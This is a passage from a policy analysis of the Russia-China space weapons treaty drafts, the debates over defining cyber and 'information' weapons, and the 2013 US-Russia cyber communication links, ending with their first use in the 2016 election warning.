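| Where space begins | About 100 km above sea level | No definition |
| Response to a violation | A treaty organization takes measures to end it | The organization can find a violation, recommend remedies and refer the case to the UN |
| Amendments | By majority vote | By consensus |
| Verification | Perhaps in a later protocol | Perhaps in a later protocol |

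Dropping "specially" slightly widened the definition of a weapon, since a device built for several purposes now fits it more easily. The definition of force became much narrower. The 2008 version clearly included jamming a satellite's radio or dazzling its camera, which interrupt the satellite's work without breaking anything. Freeland thought this version went well beyond the usual legal meaning of force, which involves violence, and wondered what it would imply for cyberattacks. Under the 2014 wording, a government could argue that an hour of jamming is not force because it intended no damage.

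### American objections and the replies

The United States answered the first draft about six months later. Rocca (2008), in *Letter dated 19 August 2008*, the American ambassador's official response, objected above all that the draft did not stop any country from developing, testing or deploying antisatellite weapons on the ground, at sea or in the air. On January 11, 2007, China had destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a ground-launched missile. Rocca argued that the draft could be read as permitting this test, because hitting your own satellite is not a hostile act. The Stimson Center's *Russia and China Propose Treaty Banning Space Weapons* reached the same conclusion about the Pentagon's plan to shoot down an American satellite in February 2008.

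Rocca also objected that countries could legally build and store weapons meant for orbit, and even test them on suborbital flights against a cooperative target. A country that had done all this could leave or break the treaty and launch its stockpile before anyone else was ready, which arms controllers call breakout.

The third complaint was that the draft had no binding system for verifying compliance, only the possibility of a later protocol. Rocca pointed out that Russian officials had conceded in 2007 that verifying a ban on antisatellite weapons was unrealistic. Rocca also asked whether a government could destroy a satellite, claim self-defense, and still comply. American negotiators had raised much the same problem in 1979, when Moscow wanted an exception for hostile satellites.

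Russia and China submitted written answers in August 2009 and again in September 2015, after the United States had criticized the revised draft. According to Reitmann, they replied that the ban on force would make it illegal to fire a ground-launched weapon at another country's satellite. China told the CD that the treaty was aimed at actions rather than weapons (UN Geneva, *Conference on Disarmament Hears from the Chairman-Designate of the First Committee*, 2015). Liu, of the Chinese foreign ministry, makes the same point in presentation slides.

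This answer describes only the treaty's ban on attacks. The treaty also bans weapons in orbit, even if nobody fires them. If a ban on attacks is enough for missiles on the ground, it is hard to see why it isn't also enough for weapons in orbit. The simpler explanation for the difference is that China had just tested a ground-launched weapon, while the United States was the country most likely to put missile defenses in space. Rocca noted that the draft would prohibit those defenses.

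On verification, China said that inspections were not essential and could come in a later protocol. Liu's slides cite two treaties that do without them, the Outer Space Treaty and the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. The second is a poor example, since the Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran an enormous secret germ weapons program. The Outer Space Treaty has a better record, but it bans weapons that neither superpower much wanted to put in orbit. On stockpiling, the slides say that a ban on placing weapons in space would suppress their development and production. That is plausible for a government that intends to comply, because it would be paying for weapons it could not use, but the ban would not stop a government planning a breakout from building them.

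The American case also had problems. In her letter, Rocca criticized the draft for leaving out ground-based antisatellite weapons, but then said that a ban on those weapons could not be effectively verified either. She also said that Washington had consistently opposed limits on its military activities in space for thirty years, although American diplomats were negotiating such a limit in Vienna in the spring of 1979. And she rejected new limits on space systems on principle, so Russia and China could not have satisfied Washington by improving the text.

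The later history supports this reading. Rocca had called two of the draft's procedures unacceptable: amendment by majority vote, and an organization with open-ended power to stop violations. The 2014 draft changed both. It also kept a rule that the treaty would take effect only after all five permanent members of the Security Council ratified it, so the United States could block it. The Obama administration still rejected the draft, although it had softened the American position by then. It said in June 2014 that it would consider arms control proposals that were equitable, effectively verifiable and good for everyone's security, according to UN Geneva (2014).

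In September the American ambassador, Robert Wood, repeated the complaints about verification, testing and stockpiling. *Annual report of the CD adopted at final meeting* (Gandenberger, 2014) reports that the Russian and Chinese delegations welcomed the comments and asked for specific proposals to improve the text. Russia suggested that governments disagreeing with the concept write an alternative. The American delegation did not offer one, and a year later it said it could not support leaving verification to later protocols.

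Russia, which had pledged since 2004 not to be the first to place weapons in space, bypassed the CD in 2014 and asked the General Assembly to endorse the idea. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the text by 126 votes to 4, with 46 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Disarmament Committee Approves Drafts on No First Placement of Arms*. The United States, Israel, Ukraine and Georgia voted against. The resolution also urged an early start on the PPWT, but it could not compel the CD to begin, and the pledge does not define a weapon.

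### Four objects and four tests

In 2008 the American delegate told the same committee that a space-based "weapon" could not be defined, the United Nations reported. Such a weapon is hard to define, although the claim also suited a government that did not want a treaty. A definition could rest on an object's design (whether someone built or converted it to harm satellites), its capability (whether it could harm one), the operator's intent (whether they mean to harm one this time) or its effect (whether it does harm one). The table applies each test to four objects, ignoring for now whether they are on the ground or in orbit.

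| Object | Design | Capability | Intent | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing satellite with a robotic arm | Missed | Caught, with every satellite that can maneuver | Caught if the operator's purpose is known | Caught after the damage |
| Ground-based missile interceptor | Missed if built to stop missiles | Caught, with much of missile defense | Missed when a country hits its own satellite | Caught if debris damages another satellite |
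| Laser that dazzles sensors | Caught only if built for dazzling | Caught, with some scientific lasers | Depends on whether dazzling counts as harm | Caught if the owner notices and says so |
| Radio jammer | Caught | Caught, with ordinary powerful transmitters | Depends on whether interruption counts as harm | Caught, with accidental interference |

Servicing satellites are the hardest case for a ban that applies before weapons are used. Raju (2026), in *Space security governance*, points out that a spacecraft with an arm for removing debris could use the arm to attack another spacecraft. Under the PPWT, the craft is a weapon if an army secretly built it to seize satellites but not if a company built it to remove debris, although an inspector might see no difference. Judging by capability would remove the need to guess intent, but any satellite with an engine can ram another, and no government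 will give up satellites with engines. Intent and effect become clear only when the arm closes on its target, which is too late if the target is a missile warning satellite.

The PPWT's definition of a weapon excludes ground-based missile interceptors because they never enter orbit. Extending the definition to ground-based systems would not settle whether interceptors are space weapons, since many were designed to hit warheads rather than satellites. In February 2008, about a week after Lavrov presented the draft, the U.S. Navy altered the software of one such interceptor and used it to destroy a failed American satellite. The U.S. government said that the satellite's fuel could have harmed people on the ground, while others, as Freeland notes, suspected an antisatellite test. The launch could have served both purposes. The PPWT's rule on force would not have applied, since the satellite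 belonged to the country that shot it down. Debris from such a shot can later hit someone else's satellite, and Reitmann asks whether governments would ever agree to call that a use of force.

A laser can temporarily blind a satellite's camera or, at higher power, permanently burn out its detector. The 2008 draft covered both. Under the 2014 draft, the legality of firing the laser would depend on whether the operator intended "damage", which the draft doesn't define. Observatories also fire lasers at satellites to measure their distance, so a government accused of blinding a camera could say it was doing the same. The satellite's owner may be the only one who knows the camera was blinded, and proving it could mean revealing how the camera works.

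The PPWT applies its design test only to things in space, so it would ban a jammer aboard a satellite but not the same jammer on a truck, even though jammers seem the easiest devices to classify as weapons because armies build them to disrupt signals and for little else. Under the 2014 draft, using the truck-mounted jammer would probably be legal too. Many jammers also drown out a receiver on Earth, such as a ship's navigation set, while the satellite keeps transmitting normally, so they do nothing to an "outer space object" under either draft. Compliance with a ban that covered all these cases would be hard to check, though VCDNP's *A Results Oriented and Form Flexible Approach to PAROS* (2026) leaves open whether governments might trust each other enough to try a binding ban on jamming anyway.

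Under the 2014 draft, objects are judged by their design and actions by their intent, so both judgments depend on what someone had in mind. NDU Press (2024) criticized both drafts for failing to distinguish accidents from deliberate attacks. A test based on effects avoids guessing about motives. It works best when the effect is visible to everyone and hard to undo, as with a cloud of debris, and worst with jamming and dazzling. It also lets countries keep their weapons, so governments that wanted a ban on weapons in orbit found it inadequate.

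### The European code and the 2013 expert report

In December 2008 the European Union proposed a voluntary code of conduct for activities in space, which did not define a weapon. Governments that signed would refrain from any action that "brings about, directly or indirectly, damage, or destruction, of space objects". They would also limit debris, notify one another of certain activities and consult when problems arose. Because the main rule applied to a country's own satellites, it would have covered China's 2007 test, which the PPWT did not. But the rule had exceptions for safety, debris reduction and self-defense. The United States could have cited the safety exception when it shot down its own satellite in 2008, and the self-defense exception had the same weakness as the PPWT's.

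This wording had little to do with the code's failure. In early 2012 the Obama administration said it would not sign the European text, after pressure from senators who feared that any limits on military activity in space would harm national security. The administration kept helping to revise the code, and by June 2014 it called the code the best near-term way to carry out transparency measures. The European Union had consulted many other countries only after writing its first drafts, and some of them resented this. Russia, China and others objected to holding the talks outside the UN, and several governments wanted only a binding treaty.

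Russia and China submitted their revised PPWT two weeks after a round of consultations on the code in Luxembourg. The Space Review's *The 2014 PPWT* said the timing was no coincidence. The European Union held its last consultations in 2015 and then dropped the project. A voluntary code can begin without consensus, but it needs the support of the main space powers, and the United States had weakened this one early on by refusing to sign.

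The other attempt took place inside the UN and produced an agreed text. A Group of Governmental Experts with 15 members, most of them from countries with space programs, met in 2012 and 2013 to consider transparency and confidence-building measures. Russia, China and European countries had sponsored the resolution that created it, and the United States later supported it. In July 2013 the group adopted a report by consensus. It recommended that governments:

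- exchange information about their space programs and military activities in space
- register their satellites and share data about their orbits
- announce launches in advance
- warn others about dangerous events, such as a large satellite falling back to Earth
- address harmful radio interference
- invite one another to visit launch sites and control centers

The experts could agree because these measures suited both sides of the argument about a treaty. Rocca had written in 2008 that the United States supported such measures as long as nobody linked them to an arms control agreement. China's ambassador said in 2014 that they and a future treaty would reinforce each other. The report let both governments keep these positions because it said that voluntary measures could contribute to binding ones, but not that they must. The experts also did not have to settle whether a robotic arm is a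 weapon, since a government can announce that its servicing satellite will approach another satellite without anyone deciding what the arm is for.

Announcing the approach does not prove that it is harmless, and a government planning an attack would not announce it, so the measures are more useful for preventing false alarms than for stopping an aggressor. They also depended on governments carrying them out at home. Much of the list was not new, because an earlier UN expert group had studied similar measures between 1991 and 1993. Reitmann found in 2025 that delegations still cited the 2013 report as a key reference, but that governments had done little to implement it.

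## Russia's information security proposals and the definition of a cyber weapon, 1998–2015

Russia brought computer warfare to the UN in 1998, three years after the CD's space committee lapsed. Its foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, wrote to the secretary-general about "information weapons" whose destructive effect might be comparable to that of weapons of mass destruction. His letter, published in the United Nations' *Letter dated 23 September 1998* (1998), came with a draft General Assembly resolution. The draft invited governments to send in their views on:

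- the military use of information technology
- the definition of "information weapon" and "information war"
- whether to ban the development, production or use of "particularly dangerous forms" of information weapons, and whether to set up an international center to monitor threats

Russia suggested banning a weapon that it was also asking other governments to define. It dropped the ban within weeks, and by late October its text referred to legal regimes "to secure" information systems and fight crime (United Nations, 1998). The General Assembly then adopted a still milder version, resolution 53/70, without a vote, in which it asked only about "basic notions" of information security and possible "international principles". Russia had at least put the subject on the Assembly's agenda, and it proposed a similar resolution every year afterward.

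Ivanov said he wanted to prevent an arms race that would divert enormous resources. Russia had defaulted on its debts the month before and could hardly afford one. The United States had also shown in the 1991 Gulf War how much its forces gained from computers and precision weapons. *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security* (McKune, 2015) traces the policy to generals in FAPSI, Russia's electronic intelligence agency, who would have known how far behind the country was.

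In August 1999, more than 60 participants from over 40 countries discussed the Russian initiative in Geneva. According to the meeting's summary, UNIDIR's *Developments in the Field of Information and Telecommunications* (1999), a few major powers had built up these capabilities and objected to limits, while countries that felt vulnerable wanted the UN to impose them. In the space debate, Moscow and Washington had each wanted to restrict a weapon the other had or might build. On information security, only Moscow of the two wanted restrictions, so it had little to offer in exchange.

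### Information security and cybersecurity

In American usage, cybersecurity means protecting networks and the data on them. Breaking into a newspaper's computers to delete an article is therefore an attack, but publishing a hostile article is not. The Russian idea of international information security covers both, because it also includes protecting a society from the effects of what people read and watch.

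The fullest statement of the Russian idea is a 2009 agreement among Russia, China and four Central Asian countries, all members of a regional security group called the Shanghai Cooperation Organization. The *Agreement on Cooperation in Ensuring International Information Security* defines an information war as a confrontation between states in the "information space" with technical and political aims. The technical aims include damaging information systems and "critically important" structures. The political aims are undermining a country's political, economic and social systems, "psychologically manipulating masses of the population", and forcing a government to take decisions that suit its opponent. Information weapons are the "technologies, tools and methods" used to wage such a war.

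Under this definition, a virus that one state uses to shut down another's power station is an information weapon. So is a news website that one state runs to destabilize another. The website counts as a weapon only because of the government's purpose, and the government can always say that it is reporting the news.

Ivanov's letter had described information war more narrowly, as damaging another country's "information resources and systems" while protecting one's own, which is fairly close to the American idea. But McKune shows that by 1999 Russia's proposed principles covered the use of information to undermine other countries' political systems.

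The 2009 agreement also bears on nuclear stability. Its annex on threats lists attacks on the command of air and missile defenses that leave a country unable to defend itself. The six member governments promised not to attack one another's information resources and to consult, normally every six months. They broadly agreed on the definition of an information weapon but did not ban such weapons or provide for inspections. Any member may withhold information if disclosing it would harm its national interests.

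### The draft codes of 2011 and 2015

Russia, China, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed a voluntary code of conduct to all member states in the United Nations' *Letter dated 12 September 2011* (2011). Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan joined them to propose a revised version in the United Nations' *Letter dated 9 January 2015* (2015).

| | 2011 draft | 2015 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No spreading of "information weapons or related technologies", with no definition | No mention of information weapons; no use of networks against international peace and security |
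| Political content | Curb material that incites terrorism, secession or extremism, or that undermines other countries' stability or their "spiritual and cultural environment" | Curb incitement to terrorism, separatism, extremism or ethnic, racial or religious hatred; no use of networks to undermine another state's stability |
| Freedom of expression | Subject to national laws | Subject to the limits that international human rights law allows |
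| Running the internet | A "multilateral" management system | All states play the same role and carry equal responsibility |

By 2015 the sponsors had dropped the term Russia had introduced at the UN. They kept the provisions on political content and control of the internet, which suggests these mattered more to them than a ban on weapons, or at least seemed easier to achieve. They never put either draft to a vote.

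### Moscow's case

Moscow's better argument concerned technical dominance. American companies supplied much of the software and equipment that other countries' governments and armies depended on. In the 2009 agreement, the members warned that technically advanced states might monopolize production and embed "hidden features" in exported products to spy on other countries or influence their critical systems. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the U.S. National Security Agency (NSA), leaked a large collection of its documents. One described how the agency intercepted shipments of network equipment and installed surveillance devices before delivery. McKune, a critic of the codes, accepts that the leaks made the complaint about dominance more credible.

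The argument about political content was also stronger than its American critics tended to admit. In 1998, U.S. military doctrine classed both psychological operations and attacks on computers as information operations. A Russian officer reading it could reasonably conclude that the Pentagon saw them as parts of one campaign. In 2011, the year of the Arab uprisings, the delegate presenting the yearly resolution said, according to the United Nations, that recent events had shown that misuse of these technologies could undermine political and social stability. Ten years later, American researchers writing in *US-Russian Contention in Cyberspace* (Zabierek, Lawrence and colleagues, 2021) listed foreign disinformation among their government's main concerns, with Russia as the chief suspect.

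### Washington's case

American officials could accept that propaganda does harm and still reject Russia's proposed solution. A government that promises to curb material undermining "political, economic and social stability" has a reason to silence its own critics and to ask other governments to silence theirs. According to *Will China and Russia's Updated Code of Conduct Get More Traction* (Grigsby, 2015), the United States and many other Western countries dismissed the 2011 draft as an attempt to justify more state control of online content and of the internet's governing bodies.

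The 2015 revision addressed this objection only in its wording. It replaced the reference to national law with one to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but quoted chiefly the passage that lets governments restrict expression. McKune points out that the UN committee overseeing the treaty requires such restrictions to be necessary and proportionate, a standard the sponsors' own censorship did not credibly meet. The revision also left out the right to privacy.

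The United States also feared a treaty that nobody could verify. It gave its reasons in a June 2011 reply to the secretary-general, printed in the United Nations' *Developments in the Field of Information and Telecommunications* (2011). Private companies own many of the networks. Anyone can get basic attack tools for free, and outsiders can't see who has them. Attackers can route code through many countries, imitate one another, or hire criminals. The United States therefore argued that measures like those of arms control would be ineffective. It preferred to apply the existing laws of war, under which an attack with any weapon must be aimed at a military objective and must not cause excessive harm to civilians.

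Russia's good faith was also in question. In the same UN document, Georgia accused Russia of heavily attacking Georgian networks during their war in August 2008. Russia has maintained that it does not use cyber tools offensively.

The American argument about tracing attacks has weakened with time. In 2011 U.S. officials wrote that a government might never identify an attacker with high confidence, but by 2018 the White House was publicly blaming the Russian military for a particular attack. A ban on using cyber weapons therefore looks somewhat easier to police now than it did in 2011, though a ban on having them does not, because of the way the weapons work.

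### One flaw, three uses

Breaking into a computer usually involves a flaw in its software, code that exploits the flaw to get in, and a payload, which is the code that acts once inside. Spying and sabotage require different payloads but can use the same flaw and the same code to get in.

The NSA reportedly found a flaw in the way Microsoft Windows handled file sharing, wrote a tool called EternalBlue to exploit it, and used the tool for years to gather intelligence. An operator could send a target computer a malformed message and make it run instructions the operator chose. The United States has not confirmed that it made the tool. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue. In May attackers used it in WannaCry, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. The attackers may have been criminals, though the U.S. government says they were North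 Korean agents. In June the tool helped spread NotPetya, which destroyed data. Zabierek and colleagues put the damage from NotPetya at about $10 billion, with victims in more than 60 countries, including Russia. Security testers also added EternalBlue to their standard kits so that companies could check whether their own computers were still vulnerable.

Suppose an arms inspector had found EternalBlue on a government server in 2016. The inspector could have told from the code that its owner could break into other people's computers, but not whether the owner meant to copy files, erase them or test the government's own defenses. Searching for a destructive payload would not have helped much either, because a programmer can write one later and deliver it through the same vulnerability.

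Access to a network is just as ambiguous. In 2020 American investigators discovered that intruders, probably Russian intelligence, had hidden code in software updates from the company SolarWinds. The breach could have affected up to 18,000 of the company's customers. Its known purpose was espionage, but Zabierek and colleagues note that the same access could have let the intruders damage the networks. They conclude that the operation went beyond traditional spying but was not an act of war.

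Inspections would also face a problem that missile inspections never had. A missile still works after an inspector has counted it, but a software flaw loses most of its value once the other side knows about it, because the manufacturer can repair it. Microsoft repaired the flaw that WannaCry later exploited in March 2017, a month before the Shadow Brokers published the tool for exploiting it, and WannaCry mostly infected computers whose owners had not installed the update. A government that declared its stock of flaws under a treaty would be giving up the stock, so counting is useless as a way to verify a cap.

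### What a test based on effects would make of Stuxnet

Governments could instead judge a cyber operation by the damage it does, much as some had proposed for antisatellite weapons. Stuxnet is the most favorable case for this approach. A Belarusian security company discovered this self-copying program in June 2010, and over the following months researchers determined that it was built to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Stuxnet searched for a particular arrangement of Siemens industrial controllers and motors. Where it found one, it recorded normal operation for days. It then changed the speed of the motors, which could wreck the centrifuges they drove, while showing operators the recorded readings. Outside experts estimated that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges. *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel were responsible, but neither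 government has acknowledged it.

Stuxnet would count as a weapon under a definition based on effect, because it physically destroyed machinery. It would also count under the 2009 agreement if a state was behind it. The legal consequences would still be open to argument, because Stuxnet killed nobody and caused only modest destruction. In their 2011 reply, the Americans wrote that governments could disagree about whether an operation was an armed attack if it did not directly cause substantial death or physical destruction.

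The same test would miss a great deal:

- **The months before the damage.** The program was already inside the plant, but it had broken nothing.
- **Nearly all the copies.** Stuxnet reached roughly 100,000 computers, and on almost all of them it found no matching equipment and did no physical harm.
- **Its close relative.** In 2011 researchers found Duqu, which shared much of Stuxnet's code but collected information instead of breaking machines.
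- **Damage that looks like wear.** Iranian engineers could see centrifuges failing without knowing that anyone was attacking them.

The first gap is the most serious for nuclear stability because an intruder waiting inside a missile command network has had no effect yet, and by the time the effect appears, it may be too late to act. A test based on effects also leaves out political content, which made it unattractive to Moscow.

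### Rules about targets and messages about incidents

Russia and the United States could agree that some targets should be off limits without defining a cyber weapon, because a rule about targets covers a power grid or a warning system whatever code an attacker uses. According to the United Nations, a UN expert group that included Russia, China and the United States recommended in 2015 that states not intentionally damage critical infrastructure through activity contrary to their obligations under international law. This wording still allows a state to enter a power company's network and keep its access for later use, as long as it does no damage.

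A useful rule for nuclear systems would have to cover intrusion as well as damage, because the victim of an intrusion cannot tell whether damage will follow. The American and Russian contributors to Zabierek and colleagues' paper agree that both countries should consider barring operations against each other's nuclear weapons systems. *Impact of ICT on the Level of Strategic Stability*, by the Russian scholar Romashkina (2022), proposes a political pledge not to attack strategic control systems. Neither side could easily verify such a pledge, and spies on both sides would dislike it, but it would require far less of the two countries than an inventory of software flaws.

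Communication about incidents was easier still. In its 2011 reply, the United States favored new or upgraded communication links for cyber incidents, among other steps, and the members of the 2009 agreement had promised to set up their own direct channels. A government that finds hostile code in a military network can send the other side the technical details and ask what it knows. The other side may lie, but the exchange doesn't require the two governments to agree on whether the code is a weapon.

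## The 2013 US–Russia cyber measures and their use of nuclear communication lines

American and Russian officials began negotiating exchanges of that kind in Moscow in February 2011. After they met again in Washington in June, Howard Schmidt, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, and Nikolay Klimashin, the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, promised three steps by the end of the year. The two militaries would exchange papers on cyber operations, the national computer emergency response teams would share information regularly, and both governments would use their existing crisis links for questions about cyber incidents. FedScoop's *U.S. Cyber Officials Meet with Russian Counterparts* contains the text of their joint statement.

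Only the exchange of papers happened on time. The *Joint Statement by President Barack Obama and President Vladimir V. Putin* (2013), issued at a summit in Northern Ireland on June 17, announced the other measures. The White House's *FACT SHEET* from the same day gives the details.

### What each government wanted

The United States proposed all three steps, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Discuss Cyber Hotline*. They matched its 2011 position at the UN, which favored communication links over limits on weapons. American officials also hoped to reach similar agreements with other rivals, especially China, according to a *Washington Post* report reposted by El Derecho del Ciberespacio (2013).

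Nakashima (2012) reported in the *Washington Post* that Russian negotiators had asked for a telephone line between the Kremlin and the White House to be used only for cyber incidents. Russia also still wanted a binding UN treaty on information security, which its officials argued for at a conference in Germany that same week. The deal with Washington left out the treaty and the dispute over controlling speech online. It also left out two of Washington's complaints at the time, economic espionage and theft by Russian criminal gangs.

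In April 2012 American officials expected to finish negotiating the cyber measures within weeks, but the talks took another fourteen months. The public record doesn't fully explain the delay. Relations were already poor, and The Moscow Times (2011) had reported new strains over Russia's disputed parliamentary elections.

The negotiators also had to name the subject, and settled on threats "to or in the use of" information and communications technologies. According to PIR Center's *Russia's Cyber Diplomacy* (2024), the Americans contributed "to" and the Russians "in the use of". "To" covers attacks on computers, while "in the use of" leaves room for harmful content. Neither government had to give up its own definition, because the new channels could work without a shared one. A response team can look up a suspicious server whether its government calls the problem cybersecurity or information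 security.

### The channels

| Measure | Who staffed it | What it carried | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| White papers | The two defense ministries | Unclassified papers on military strategy | Secret plans and capabilities |
| Response team link | US-CERT, part of the Department of Homeland Security, and its Russian counterpart | Technical traces of malware that seemed to come from the other country | Personal data, and any ruling on who was responsible |
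| NRRC link | Duty officers at the State Department and the Russian Defense Ministry, around the clock | Written inquiries about serious incidents, and warnings of cyber exercises | Everyday hacking |
| Voice line | The White House cybersecurity coordinator and the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council | Conversation during a crisis | The two presidents, who had their own hotline |
| Working group | Officials from both governments, led by the two at either end of the voice line | Discussion of threats, rules and further measures | Incidents as they happened |

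The United States gave Russia the Pentagon's cyber strategy shortly before publishing it in July 2011, so Moscow learned little that it wouldn't have read anyway. In December, Russia delivered a Defense Ministry paper on the "information space". This paper was more useful to Washington because it accepted that the law of armed conflict applies to cyber operations, which China had not yet done. Russian officials have said, however, that more rules may be needed.

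The response teams were to handle the routine work. If US-CERT found malware communicating with a computer in Russia, it could send the computer's internet address to the Russian team, which could then investigate or block it without diplomacy or a theory about motives. The link was not quite ready on the day of the announcement. The presidents declared that they had established it, but the White House wrote in its fact sheet that it was still arranging the exchange of data.

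The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers (NRRCs) were for more serious cases. Their link was already running, so the presidents only had to authorize its use for cyber messages. An American official told Nakashima that an incident would have to be of "such substantial concern that it could be perceived as threatening national security", and that the channel was "not to be used every day". The governments could also use the channel to announce cyber exercises that might look like attacks, much as they announce missile tests.

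Russia had asked for the voice line, and the presidents ordered their staffs to set it up within the secure system that already carried the leaders' hotline. Journalists have often confused these links, partly because of this shared system. AFP's *US, Russia plan hotline to prevent cyber war* (2012) gave "Nuclear Risk Reduction Center" as the hotline's official name, and four years later NBC Philadelphia called the NRRC link the "Red Phone". The hotline, the NRRC link and the cyber voice line are separate. In an emergency, duty officers can pass on an NRRC message at any hour, but a call on the voice line achieves little unless both officials are available and have the authority to speak for their governments.

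The working group first met on November 21 and 22, 2013, in Washington. Klimashin led the Russian side and Michael Daniel, Schmidt's successor, led the American one. They discussed how to carry out the new measures, as well as rules for state behavior, crime and defense. The White House's *Joint Statement on the Inaugural Meeting of the U.S.-Russia Bilateral Presidential Commission* lists strategic stability as one purpose of the measures. But in another statement on June 17 (White House, 2013), the presidents had agreed that their foreign and defense ministers would discuss strategic stability in talks separate from those on cyber.

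The working group belonged to the Bilateral Presidential Commission, a framework for cooperation among more than sixty government agencies. In their joint statement, the presidents put the working group, but not the three communication links, under the commission.

### Malware in a power grid

Suppose an American power company finds hostile code in the computers that control its substations. The code hasn't done anything yet, but every night it contacts a server in Russia. The Russian military may be running that server. A criminal may be renting it, or a third country may be using it in the hope that Washington will blame Moscow. An inquiry would go roughly like this:

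1. The company reports the code to US-CERT, whose analysts record the server's address and the features that identify the code.
2. US-CERT sends these details to the Russian response team and asks it to look into the server.
3. If officials in Washington think the code threatens national security, they also draft a formal inquiry.
4. The State Department's center sends the inquiry to the Defense Ministry in Moscow, where staff translate it and pass it to whichever agency can investigate.
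5. The agency investigates, and the reply comes back over the same link.
6. If the lights go out before the reply arrives, the cybersecurity coordinator can call the deputy secretary on the voice line.

Sending the message takes little time. Much of the delay comes earlier. The company may take months to notice the code. Intelligence officers may then object to the second step, because if the Russian government did plant the code, US-CERT would be telling it exactly what the Americans had found. Officials in Washington also have to agree on how strongly to point at Russia. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*, Daniel told the committee that conflicting cultures at the intelligence agencies commonly delay public attributions. A private inquiry needn't accuse anyone, but officials would probably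 have some of the same arguments over its wording.

In Moscow, the inquiry may reach the people who planted the code, or their colleagues. When Washington asked about election hacking in 2016, a cyber center of the Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's main domestic intelligence agency, analyzed the data and prepared the answer. The agency also has no deadline for answering. Neither the presidents' joint statement nor the White House fact sheet mentions one.

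Washington would learn very little from a bare denial, because Moscow would deny planting the code whether it was innocent or guilty. Practical help would be better evidence. As an invented example, suppose Washington starts with even odds that Moscow is responsible, and that an innocent Moscow would hand over the server's records 60% of the time and a guilty Moscow 10% of the time. If the records arrive, the probability that Moscow is guilty falls from 50% to about 14%. If Moscow sends only a denial, the probability rises to about 69%. An innocent government that refused to help, perhaps to protect its own sources or because the question offended it, would therefore look more suspicious than before Washington asked.

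A missile launch notice is easier to trust than an answer to a question about malware. The government about to fire the missile knows the facts and wants the other side to know them, and the other side can soon confirm the notice by satellite. A victim of malware has to ask about it, and the government best placed to answer may have a reason to lie.

According to Paganini (2016), in *Presidential Election*, Moscow asked Washington in November 2016 to explain reports that American military hackers had broken into Russia's critical infrastructure and were ready to strike. If those reports were true, American officials would have been no more likely to confirm them than Russian officials would be in the power grid case.

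### The freeze after Crimea

The working group planned to hold its second meeting in Russia in 2014. That spring Russia seized Crimea, and the Obama administration suspended the work of the Bilateral Presidential Commission. According to PIR Center, the second meeting never took place.

The freeze did not formally affect the communication links, because they were not part of the commission. But it ended the only regular meeting where officials could discuss how to use them. The group had met once, and the links were still new.

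### The election warning of 2016

On June 14, 2016, the *Washington Post* reported that Russian government hackers had broken into the network of the Democratic National Committee. Daniel considered the breach ordinary espionage and a matter for the FBI. Most officials were slow to consider that Russia might try to influence the election by publishing what it had stolen. The White House took the threat more seriously only after stolen emails appeared online and the CIA director, John Brennan, briefed senior officials on new intelligence.

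It then held back because it feared looking partisan, damaging public confidence in the vote, and provoking Moscow to do more. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence lists four warnings that American officials delivered by other routes before using the cyber channel. Secretary of State John Kerry spoke to his Russian counterpart, Sergey Lavrov. Brennan called the head of the FSB on August 4, and Obama confronted Putin in China on September 5. Both Russians denied everything. On October 7, the day the United States publicly blamed Russia, National Security Adviser Susan Rice gave the Russian ambassador a written message from Obama.

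On October 31, eight days before the election, the administration sent a message over the NRRC link. It was the first time either government had used the cyber channel, which they had announced more than three years earlier. According to a *New York Times* report quoted by Election Law Blog, the White House later confirmed the message and said it concerned malicious activity aimed at state election systems. The message referred to the public accusation of October 7 and to the scanning of those systems. Officials told NBC that the administration also stated in the message that the law of armed conflict applies in cyberspace and that Washington would hold Russia to it.

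Rice told the senators that she did not see the message as an escalation. Russian officials had often complained that Washington bypassed official channels, and this message used one. But James Stavridis, a retired admiral who had commanded NATO's forces in Europe, called it "a dramatic step", according to The Independent.

The blog Electrospaces, in *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016), questioned the choice on other grounds. The link was meant for technical information about intrusions that one side might misread, but Washington used it to send a political warning about activity it believed was deliberate. Kerry could have telephoned Lavrov, but diplomats prefer writing when exact wording matters. The leaders' hotline may have seemed too alarming.

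Nobody has reported a call on the voice line. Rice had limited discussion of what was then the two countries' most serious cyber dispute to a small group of senior officials. Daniel, the American official responsible for the voice line, was not in that group and did not see the most sensitive intelligence until after the election.

### What came back

The Senate committee knew of eight messages in the exchange, four from each side, but found only three substantive. The Americans followed their first message with more technical data. Moscow denied any connection with the activity and said Russia had also been a victim of some of it. The other five messages were presumably acknowledgments or similar. The committee obtained copies from the State Department, but most of their wording is blacked out in its public report.

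Russian officials describe a similar sequence of events but judge it differently. Oleg Khramov, by then deputy secretary of the Security Council, told the newspaper *Kommersant* that the first American message was vague and repeated media reports. He said a second message, with specific internet addresses, arrived in early 2017, and that Russia gave "exhaustive answers" but Washington never followed up (The Moscow Times' *Russia Reveals U.S. Appeals for Help in Election Hacking Investigation* (2017)). An official from the FSB's cyber center later said that Russia had sent its full answer before Donald Trump's inauguration on January 20. He said Russia would publish the correspondence if Washington agreed, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Is Ready to Publish Correspondence on Alleged U.S. Election 'Interference'* (2018).

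If Khramov's dates are right, the detailed technical exchange the channel was meant for took place after the election. An American intelligence official told NBC that the first message was "muddled" because it set no clear limit and threatened no clear consequence, and called the Russian reply noncommittal.

It is unclear whether the message had any effect. Senior Obama administration officials told the committee they believed their warnings had worked. Rice thought Russia could have done more and chose not to. But the committee concluded only that the warnings "may or may not have tempered" what Moscow did. It found that the release of stolen emails, the covert social media campaign and the penetration of state voting systems all continued through Election Day. Even if the warnings did restrain Russia, the October message probably contributed little. It was the last of them, and American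 officials believed Obama had already delivered the warning when he spoke to Putin in September.

### Whether the links still work

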